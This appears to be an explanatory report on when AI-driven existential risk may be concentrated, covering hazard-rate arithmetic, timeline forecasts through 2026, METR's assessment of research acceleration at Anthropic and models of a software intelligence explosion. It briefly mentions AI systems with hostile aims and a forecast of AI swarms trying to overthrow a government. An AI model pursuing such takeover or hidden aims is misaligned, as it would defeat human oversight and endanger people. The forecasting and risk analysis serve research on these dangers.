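# The most dangerous years of advanced AI development, and proposed ways through them

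## What makes a period dangerous, and how is the danger measured?

Many researchers who study the risk of catastrophe from artificial intelligence expect most of that risk to fall within a limited period, lasting from a few years to a few decades. They usually describe the period as beginning when AI systems design their own successors, and ending when people have either brought very powerful AI under lasting control or permanently lost control of it. Whether the danger is temporary affects what governments and AI companies should do. An agreement or technical safeguard that holds for ten years might remove most of a brief danger, but a permanent one would require permanent measures.

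The idea of a uniquely dangerous period is older than modern AI, and it relies on a way of measuring risk that works equally well for asteroids and nuclear weapons.

### Hazard rates and cumulative risk

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes existential risks as those that threaten the entire future of humanity. Existential catastrophes also include some outcomes that people would survive, such as a collapse of civilisation with no recovery or a dystopia with no way out. Covid-19 may have killed more than 25 million people, but it was not close to being an existential catastrophe.

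The hazard rate is the chance that such a catastrophe happens in a given year, if it has not happened before. Cumulative risk is the chance that it happens at some point during a longer period, and it equals one minus the product of the yearly chances of survival. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the chance of surviving ten years is 0.99 to the tenth power, or 90.4%, which leaves a cumulative risk of 9.6%. At 0.1% a year, the cumulative risk over a century is 9.5%.

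These totals are almost the same, but the two cases call for different responses. Suppose a safeguard halves the hazard rate for ten years and then lapses. In the first case, it covers the whole dangerous decade and cuts the cumulative risk from 9.6% to 4.9%. In the second, it covers only a tenth of the dangerous century, and the risk falls from 9.5% to about 9.1%. The same safeguard therefore reduces the risk roughly ten times as much when the danger is concentrated in one decade, provided it is in place during that decade.

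Over very long periods, how the hazard rate changes matters more than how high it is today. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) gives the chance of surviving forever as e^(−X), where X is the sum of the hazard rate over all future time. The paper calls X the cumulative risk. When X is small, it nearly equals the probability of catastrophe, so an X of 0.1 means a 9.5% chance. The chance of surviving forever is above zero only if X is finite, and a constant hazard rate, however small, makes X infinite. At a constant 0.1% a year, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting a thousand years and less than one chance in 20,000 of lasting ten thousand. If the rate instead starts at 0.1% a year and halves at the end of each century, X is 0.2 and the chance of surviving forever is about 82%.

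Anyone who expects a long human future must expect the hazard rate to fall a long way and stay low. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will soon drop to a lasting low level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept the hypothesis but note, citing the philosopher David Thorstad, that people have rarely defended it.

### From the "time of perils" to the "acute risk period"

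The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined civilisations on many planets that discover science and with it the means to destroy themselves. Some set limits on what they may do and survive this period, and others perish. He wrote that humans are the first species on Earth able to wipe itself out and also the first able to leave for other planets, and that the same technology gave them both powers. He estimated that this period would last a few centuries, so a moment chosen at random from Earth's 4.5 billion years would have less than one chance in 10 million of falling within it.

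The moral philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar claim ten years earlier. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he called the next few centuries the most important in human history, and in *On What Matters* (2011) he wrote that people now live during "the hinge of history". Parfit thought that if humanity acts wisely, it will survive its most dangerous and decisive period, and its descendants could then spread through the galaxy. MacAskill points out in *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) that Parfit asserted this in print without arguing for it. The one argument he gave was in a 2015 talk, where he said that once people live on several worlds, a disaster on one would no longer end humanity.

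According to MacAskill, also a philosopher, the hypothesis needs more than high risk today. If the risk will be higher still in some later century, that century may matter more. If the risk stays high forever, humanity can expect a short future whatever anyone does now, and averting one catastrophe leaves only a little time before the next. And if nobody can reduce the risk, the hypothesis is only of historical interest. MacAskill thinks the present is quite unlikely to be the hinge of history, but he defines the hinge as the time when a given amount of resources can do the most good. The most dangerous century might not fit that definition, because people then could understand too little to use their resources well.

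In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord dates the dangerous period from the first atomic bomb test in 1945 and expects it to last no more than a few centuries. He measures the danger as the chance of existential catastrophe over a hundred years, which he put at about 1 in 6 from all sources. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk of February 2024, he restated his best guesses for individual sources: 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, 1 in 30 from pandemics and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values. None of the figures had moved far in five years, though he judged that the climate risk had fallen, the nuclear risk had risen, and changes in AI and pandemics had raised the risk in some ways and lowered it in others.

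Ord's estimates are one careful person's judgement, and there is no record of past extinctions to test them against. He said that each could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts the risk from AI anywhere from about 3% to 30%. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates*, a response written soon after his book, called even that margin surprisingly narrow and argued that uncertainty of orders of magnitude may still be appropriate.

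Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI covers a whole century. It is consistent with a hazard rate of about 0.1% a year if the risk is spread evenly, or about 1% a year if it all falls within a single decade. The estimate therefore gives a reason to worry about this century, but showing that any particular decade is more dangerous than the rest requires a separate argument about how AI develops.

AI safety writers had begun to make such an argument before Ord's book appeared, using the term "acute risk period". An early example is a fundraising statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley. MIRI (2017) argued that to reach a good long-term future, humanity needs a stable period to work out what it wants and how to get it. The acute risk period has to end first, because while AI threatens catastrophe within decades, people will have to make irreversible decisions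 in a hurry and will probably make terrible ones. MIRI expected some new technology to end the acute risk period. It thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was to build an AI system with the minimum ability needed and use it on a small set of science and engineering tasks.

The phrase "acute risk period" has since come to be used more loosely. LessWrong, an online forum where much of the AI safety discussion takes place, defines it as the part of history in which it is possible to destroy all of civilisation, and gives nuclear war as an example alongside AI. By that definition, the period may have begun decades ago and will end only when humanity is mature and has spread across the stars. Sagan, Parfit and Ord were also writing about a period of centuries. The claim about AI is that a large share of the danger falls within a much shorter part of that period, lasting years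 or a few decades.

### Transition risk and background risk

A hazard rate combines danger from two different sources, which Bostrom distinguished in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). His "state risk", also called background risk, comes from being in a vulnerable condition and builds up for as long as the condition lasts. His "step risk", also called transition risk, comes from passing through a change, and people incur it once.

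Asteroids are the standard example of background risk. As EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains, if nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029, because the period is a year longer. The creation of superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work, is the standard example of transition risk. If the first such system turns out to have hostile aims, the harm comes from having built it, and taking twice as long over the transition does not in itself double the chance of that harm.

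Trammell and Aschenbrenner express the same distinction in terms of the hazard rate. For background risk, the rate depends on the level of technology a society has reached, so risk keeps accruing if development stops at a dangerous level. For transition risk, the rate depends on how fast technology is advancing, so it drops to zero when development stops.

The EA Forum page argues that most existential risk is probably transition risk, since human-made dangers far outweigh natural ones and tend to come from change. This inference seems hasty, because nuclear arsenals are human-made, yet the risk of their use is a background risk that has been building since the Cold War. AI can also pose both kinds of risk. Switching on the first superintelligence is a transition risk, while a world in which thousands of groups own AI that can help design a pandemic has a background risk that adds to the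 total every year.

Waiting trades one kind of risk for the other. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that superintelligence could reduce most other risks, so a delay leaves humanity exposed for longer to dangers such as synthetic biology. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, Bostrom judged the background risk of waiting to be low compared with the transition risk from AI. Someone who thinks engineered viruses are much more dangerous than he does could accept his distinction and still conclude that waiting is the greater risk.

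### The vocabulary of AI progress

Developers train today's leading AI systems by running a program that adjusts billions of numbers inside each system, a little at a time, so that its output on a huge set of examples improves. For a language model, the examples are text, about a trillion words by Ord's rough count in 2024.

AI systems improve through more compute or better algorithms. Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI, and most of it sits in large data centres. Algorithms are the methods that determine how much ability a given amount of compute yields. Compute is easier to limit because inspectors can count the chips in a building, whereas a better algorithm may fit on a few pages that someone could memorise.

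For now, human researchers do most of the work of finding better algorithms and planning training runs, with help from AI tools. In automated AI research, AI systems design and train their successors. If each generation does this better than the last, progress can accelerate, and when this happens rapidly it is called an intelligence explosion. In the best-known version, which MacAskill associates with Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, a single system overtakes the combined intelligence of humanity in perhaps days or weeks. A process that took several years would also count as an intelligence explosion, and would give people more time to react.

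Top-expert-level AI matches or slightly exceeds the best human experts at nearly all mental work. Superintelligence far exceeds them, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define it as AI "vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks". The difference matters because human experts have some hope of checking the work of a system about as good as they are.

Misalignment means that an AI system has aims that its developers did not intend and would reject. The term is narrower than "AI risk" because it excludes systems that faithfully help their owners seize power, or that upset the nuclear balance while working as designed. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* objects that Ord does not make clear whether his 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned" AI includes deliberate misuse and a slow handover of power to machines. Two people who both put the risk at 10% may therefore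 be estimating the risk of different catastrophes.

### Dates or events

One way to mark the dangerous period is by calendar dates, such as 2027 to 2035. Dates are useful to a legislature that has to set a budget, and they can later be checked against events. But they assume a particular pace of development. If governments held AI at its present level for five years, the transition risk would move to the years after the limits ended and would not have passed by 2035.

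The second way to mark the period is by events. It opens when AI can automate AI research and closes when some lasting safeguard exists. Because the dates shift with technical progress, a delay or a sudden breakthrough does not make the description false. Forecasters whose dates are decades apart can still agree on the events.

Marking the period by events has its own drawbacks. Automation is gradual, so two observers could place the start years apart, depending on whether they look for AI that does half of the research or all of it. The end is even harder to date. MIRI tied it to a technology. Ord hopes for what he calls existential security, a state in which risk is low and institutions keep it low, and he expects the work towards it to take decades. Under LessWrong's definition, the period lasts until there are settlements among the stars. A safeguard can also seem lasting and then fail,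 so people might believe the period was over while they were still in it.

A period marked by events also has no fixed length, and the total background risk depends on how long it lasts. At a hazard rate of 1% a year, the cumulative risk is 9.6% if a safeguard arrives ten years after the period opens and 26% if it arrives after thirty.

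## Which years are said to be the most dangerous?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research, and perhaps to become superintelligent, between about 2027 and the early 2030s. Others spread the chance of advanced AI over several decades, with a midpoint as late as 2050. Almost all of these forecasts are for a technical milestone rather than a catastrophe, so they identify dangerous years only if the danger follows soon after the milestone.

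### Forecasts of 2027 to the early 2030s

The most detailed early forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described in *AI 2027* how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians (the dates by which they thought arrival was as likely as not) were somewhat later.

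The group forecasts when several AI milestones will be reached. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A superhuman AI researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Another milestone, "top-expert-dominating AI", is close to the top-expert-level AI defined earlier.

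The forecast dates moved closer during 2026. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In July, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median for the full automation of AI research in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a proposal for a slowdown published the same month, has superintelligence arriving in 2030 unless the American and Chinese governments act to delay it.

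A simple model that the AI Futures Project published in August shows how such a date is calculated. Coding uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo put it at 2x, assumed that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and guessed that an automated coder corresponds to 20x. The excess must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. If the uplift in August was instead 1.2x, the upper figure from a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, the same calculation gives spring 2029. With the original 2x but a doubling time of ten months, it gives early 2030. Quite large errors in the inputs therefore move the date by a year or two, as long as growth is exponential.

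In November 2026 the group brought its dates forward again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive during 2027, and gave a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, had suggested a similar range in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026). The title comes from the film of Sagan's novel *Contact*, in which an astronomer wants to ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Amodei wrote that "powerful AI", which he compares to a country of geniuses in a data centre, could be one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. In support of the shorter estimate, he cited the steady rise in AI's abilities over many years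 and the amount of Anthropic's code that AI was already writing.

More recent forecasts give the earliest dates. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave three public lectures in November. Speaking for himself, he said that a swarm of AI systems might try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three, according to a Japanese article on Head Topics, *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」* (2026). The article gives two reasons for his estimate. AI systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results within about a month, and METR had just reported that progress at Anthropic was speeding up.

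The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is somewhat less likely than not, but he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even in the AI safety community, most people expect extreme risks in a few years rather than a few months.

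### The evidence from inside Anthropic

The biggest reason for the change in November was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed researchers and examined internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times.

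The estimate is based largely on Anthropic's own index of model ability. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes METR's finding that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

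From these numbers, Lifland and colleagues estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive version, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They tried several ways of extrapolating from the new figure. The earliest result, February 2027, came from keeping only the runs of their existing model that matched METR's estimate. Extrapolating the productivity growth reported by Anthropic's staff gave mid-2028, and most of the other methods gave dates in the second half of 2027.

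The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them depend on data from one company, and several depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic's employees say about themselves. Employees using the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports, while the company's measured progress had roughly doubled. Some of that gap is expected, since research also needs compute and time for experiments, but the gap is still a reason to be careful with forecasts based on self-reports.

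The 1.9 figure also depends on how METR analysed the data. The news site Bot Mutiny, in *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods, and 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that the all-developer figure might be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

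Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He said the material was commercially sensitive and could have shown others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to know by how much. The assessment is good evidence that something changed at Anthropic, but much weaker evidence for any particular month in 2027.

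### Longer trends and their limits

Before November, forecasters relied most on METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50% or 80%. The best models' 80% horizon rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to about four hours in early 2026.

For years the time horizon doubled about every seven months, or a little over threefold growth a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from early 2026, put the recent rate at about tenfold a year. Kokotajlo's estimate of a four-month doubling time implies eightfold growth a year.

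METR can no longer follow this trend properly, because the best models can do nearly all the tasks in its test. Such a model might have a horizon of 20 hours or of 200. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The forecasters also disagree about how long a horizon an automated coder would need. In April, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the required horizon, at 80% success, from three years to one.

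The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, so harder tests can extend the scale when models master the old ones. In August the AI Futures Project put the leading score at 161 and its growth at 15 points a year. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted different curves to four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before answering.

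The results of such indexes depend on which tests they include. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd guesses that Anthropic's index gives more weight to coding and to tasks a model carries out on its own, while progress at the top of Epoch's comes more from mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding matters more than mathematics for automating AI research.

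A more basic objection is that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. On real tasks at OpenAI, models reached 80% success only for work of about 16 minutes, even after he adjusted for unclear instructions and faulty tools. At Google, the figure was about nine minutes. Horizons inferred from the capability indexes were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

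A gap of this size would not by itself push the dates back far. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling. Part of the gap also arises because METR bases its task times on a generally skilled programmer, while a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. Naam's claim about growth matters more. He finds that the real-world horizon at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the gap and the resulting delay will keep growing. But his evidence covers only four months at one company, and he has no comparable figures from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

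Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent speed-up. METR ruled out only faster growth in training compute as the cause, so both findings could be true. If the economists are right, progress should slow when growth in these inputs slows.

### "This decade or bust"

A well-known argument for the early dates also relies on slower growth in inputs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* with Trammell, made it in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that it is "this decade or bust" for AI that matches human experts, because developers are using up gains they can make only once. They have raised spending on training from modest sums towards hundreds of billions of dollars, switched to chips designed for AI, and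 found many of the easier improvements in algorithms. None of this can continue at the same rate for long. If spending on the largest project grew fivefold a year from $100 billion, it would pass $60 trillion after four years, about half of the world's yearly output.

The argument becomes exact with one assumption. Nobody knows how much compute the breakthrough needs, so suppose that each multiplication of compute is equally likely to be enough: going from 10 units to 100 is as promising as going from 100 to 1,000. The chance of a breakthrough in a given year is then proportional to the logarithm of that year's growth. Compare a year in which compute grows 5x with a year in which it grows 1.5x:

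ln 5 / ln 1.5 = 1.61 / 0.41 ≈ 4

The year of fast growth carries about four times the chance.

Suppose the required amount is equally likely to lie anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, within the next millionfold increase. At 5x a year, developers cover 11.6% of that range each year and 47% in four years. If growth then falls to 1.5x a year, they cover only 2.9% each year and need another 18 years for the rest. Nearly half the probability therefore falls in the first four years, with the rest spread over the next 18. This explains how a forecaster can expect AI very soon and still think it quite possible that it will take until the 2040s.

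The assumption of equal chances may be wrong. If the breakthrough could need up to a trillion times today's compute, the same four years of fast growth cover only 23% of the range, and most of the probability falls later. The breakthrough may also depend on an idea that researchers find after enough years of thought, rather than on more compute. In that case, its yearly chance would not drop just because companies buy fewer chips.

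The growth might also last longer than Aschenbrenner expects. 80,000 Hours notes that Anthropic's revenue would reach $10 trillion in two years if its recent growth continued. Kokotajlo does not expect that, but even much slower growth would pay for a lot of compute. If AI systems take over the research, the amount of research could grow fastest after the growth in chips has slowed.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the fast growth in time horizons partly to a shift of compute into reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. Developers could raise spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of the total, and the post predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once it was no longer small. METR's findings at Anthropic so far are evidence against a slowdown, though they come from a different measure.

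### Later and wider forecasts

The best-known late forecast comes from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050 and the median superforecaster forecast it in 2047. The definition of AGI is demanding because it requires an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

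The dates also apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median estimate of that chance was 80%. An expert who held both median views would see about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so their overall median would be later than 2050. The panel answered in April and May, before METR's assessment of Anthropic, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

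Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, falls between the two groups. In July 2026, its forecasters predicted "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The second must meet a much higher standard, which includes enough skill with robotics to assemble a detailed model car from instructions.

### Disagreements about dates and about definitions

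These forecasts look even further apart when they appear side by side without the events they describe.

| Forecaster | Made in | Event | Date or chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, in 80,000 Hours | July 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Median end of 2028 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody slows AI down | Probably 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Top-expert-dominating AI | 35–65% before 2028 |
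| thezvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| Christiano, in Head Topics | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About one in three within a year |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

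The two Metaculus dates are four years apart mostly because they rest on different definitions. Definitions also explain part of the gap between the 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher and the expert panel's 2050 date, since an AI could automate AI research while still being worse than a good lawyer or teacher at their jobs. The AI Futures Project also assumes that development goes as fast as the technology allows. Someone who expects regulation or a shortage of electricity to slow development could accept its technical analysis and still give a later date.

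Different definitions don't explain all of the disagreement. Top-expert-dominating AI is about as demanding a milestone as the panel's AGI, but the AI Futures Project's range is 35–65% before 2028, while the panel's answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050. Even the low end of the AI Futures Project's range is close to the panel's figure for 22 years later. The two groups disagree about how fast AI is improving and how far benchmark results carry over to real work, as do Naam and the AI Futures Project. Thezvi and Lifland, by contrast, use the same milestone and differ only modestly about its chance of arriving in 2027.

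The terms for the danger itself are the least precise. thezvi distinguishes between the dates when AI takes over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, and when people die. Lifland wrote in November that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use such phrases to mean extinction, while others mean a gradual loss of influence.

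## Why might the danger be packed into so short a time?

The dangerous period might be short because AI abilities could improve much faster than they do now once AI systems do most AI research. Governments, safety researchers and the public would still need months or years to understand a problem and respond to it, so many years' worth of dangers could arrive before anyone had time to prepare.

### How AI research could speed itself up

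Most versions of the argument concern software, meaning the algorithms, code and training data behind an AI system. New chips take years to design and manufacture, but a company can use a better AI system on its next project almost immediately. Researchers use the term "software intelligence explosion" for an intelligence explosion that needs no extra chips.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an explosion might happen. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The scenario starts with AI systems that do research as well as the best human experts. A company runs many copies of such a system on chips it already owns. The copies find better software, which lets the same chips run more copies or more capable ones,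 and these then find the next improvement.

The AI research workforce could be huge from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can produce about 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true figure could be ten times higher or lower. The leading AI companies now employ thousands of researchers. The estimate assumes that expert-level AI will need no more computing power to run than today's models, but even if it needed a hundred times as much, the company would have the equivalent of 200,000 researchers.

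A bigger workforce makes research faster, but progress keeps accelerating only if each improvement adds enough to the workforce to make up for ideas getting harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives two examples of easy gains that developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data and finding the right balance between model size and the amount of data.

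### The returns to research

The number r summarises this balance. Each time the total research effort to date doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that AI does with a given amount of compute.

Suppose r is 1.2 and AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. To double software efficiency, the company must multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/1.2), or 1.78. Each doubling therefore takes 1.78 times as much research as the one before. But the AI workforce has also doubled, because each chip now does twice as much, so the doubling takes only 1.78 / 2 = 0.89 times as long. For any value of r:

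time for a doubling = 2^(1/r − 1) × time for the previous doubling

If the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings (a gain of about a thousandfold) take 98 months at r = 0.8, 25 months at r = 1.2 and 13 months at r = 2. At r = 1, every doubling takes four months, so ten take 40 months. The difference is proportionally larger for the tenth doubling alone, which takes 19 months at r = 0.8 and about five days at r = 2.

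Faster doublings could concentrate the same danger into a shorter time. Suppose that passing through the ten doublings carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, whatever the speed. If that risk is spread evenly over 98 months, the hazard rate is about 1.3% a year. If it falls within 13 months, the rate is about 9% a year.

The value of r can't stay above 1 forever, because software will eventually approach physical limits. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025) also models how far software can improve before it reaches those limits, though nobody knows how far that is. If only three doublings remain, even a high r produces a brief spurt of progress rather than an explosion.

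### How large is r?

Researchers estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In Tadepalli's central case, software efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading AI companies about 2.4-fold. The natural logarithms of these figures are 0.92 and 0.86, which gives an r of 1.07.

Tadepalli compares this result with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill. The last column below shows what the formula gives for each central estimate, again with a first doubling of four months.

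| Estimate | Based on | r | Range | Months for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | 82 |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | Several measures of AI efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 33 |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 25 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 23 |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 14 |
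| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | Several areas of software | None given | 1–4 | 10–40 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values above and below 1, so the data cannot show whether progress would speed up or slow down after full automation.

The estimates may also be biased. Chan and colleagues point out that the estimates come from years when compute was growing fast. Some algorithms, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more at large scale, so part of the apparent software progress may come from having more chips. If so, r would be lower with compute fixed. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, and including them could raise r.

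Chan and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's estimates were right and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about 17 months of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. The calculation relies on a doubtful feature of Ho and Whitfill's averages, in which doubling the number of researchers working at the same time makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Tadepalli's model rules this out, because researchers who work side by side tend to duplicate each other's efforts. If doubling the researchers only doubles the pace, and r stays the same, the tenfold increase takes about 23 months.

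A more basic problem is that the usual models treat enough weak researchers as equal to one strong one. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore sets two conditions for an explosion. AI must become more efficient at the research tasks it can already do, and it must take over the remaining tasks quickly enough. If it takes them over too slowly, the company's many AI researchers end up waiting for a few humans. And unless AI becomes more efficient, the same compute has to cover more and more tasks, so the workforce never grows.

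Each condition has its own version of r, and both must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for taking over tasks, though both ranges extend below 1. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The figure depends mostly on how fast efficiency is improving. Explosions occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Published estimates of that growth rate differ by a factor of ten.

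### Would a shortage of compute stop it?

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company multiplied its researchers by a thousand without buying more chips, each would have a thousandth as much compute for experiments. Tadepalli's model does not account for this limit.

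How much scarce compute would slow AI research depends on whether good thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), represent this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is above 1, a company can make up for scarce compute with more or better researchers, and a software explosion is possible. If σ is below 1, research output has a ceiling that adding AI researchers cannot raise. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find so quickly that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI. Nobody has seen that happen, so a σ below 1 nearly rules out a purely software-driven explosion.

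Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but the results were inconclusive. Chan and colleagues trace the uncertainty to whether researchers can learn what works from small models. If they can, a fixed stock of chips can support many experiments. If they have to test ideas near the size of the largest models, the experiments grow along with those models, and the limited data available suggest that a software explosion is impossible. More efficient algorithms don't solve this by themselves, because they make the largest models more powerful in the same proportion as they reduce the compute needed for experiments.

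Training also takes time, and the largest runs can last three months or more. If every doubling of software efficiency required a new three-month run, ten doublings would take at least 30 months, whatever the value of r. Developers can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model after its main training, but nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

The assumption of fixed compute also leaves out growth in the supply of chips, which would make progress faster. The world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, and more capable AI brings in money to buy more chips. Progress could therefore stay fast for years even with an r below 1. A later explosion would also have more chips to run on, as Kokotajlo says in interview highlights published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026).

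### How much research was AI doing in 2026?

Anthropic has published the most direct measure, its R&D Automation Index. The company sorted its AI research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how much of the work AI did. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems completed about 1% of the work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. Outsiders can't check the ratings because Anthropic released only the totals.

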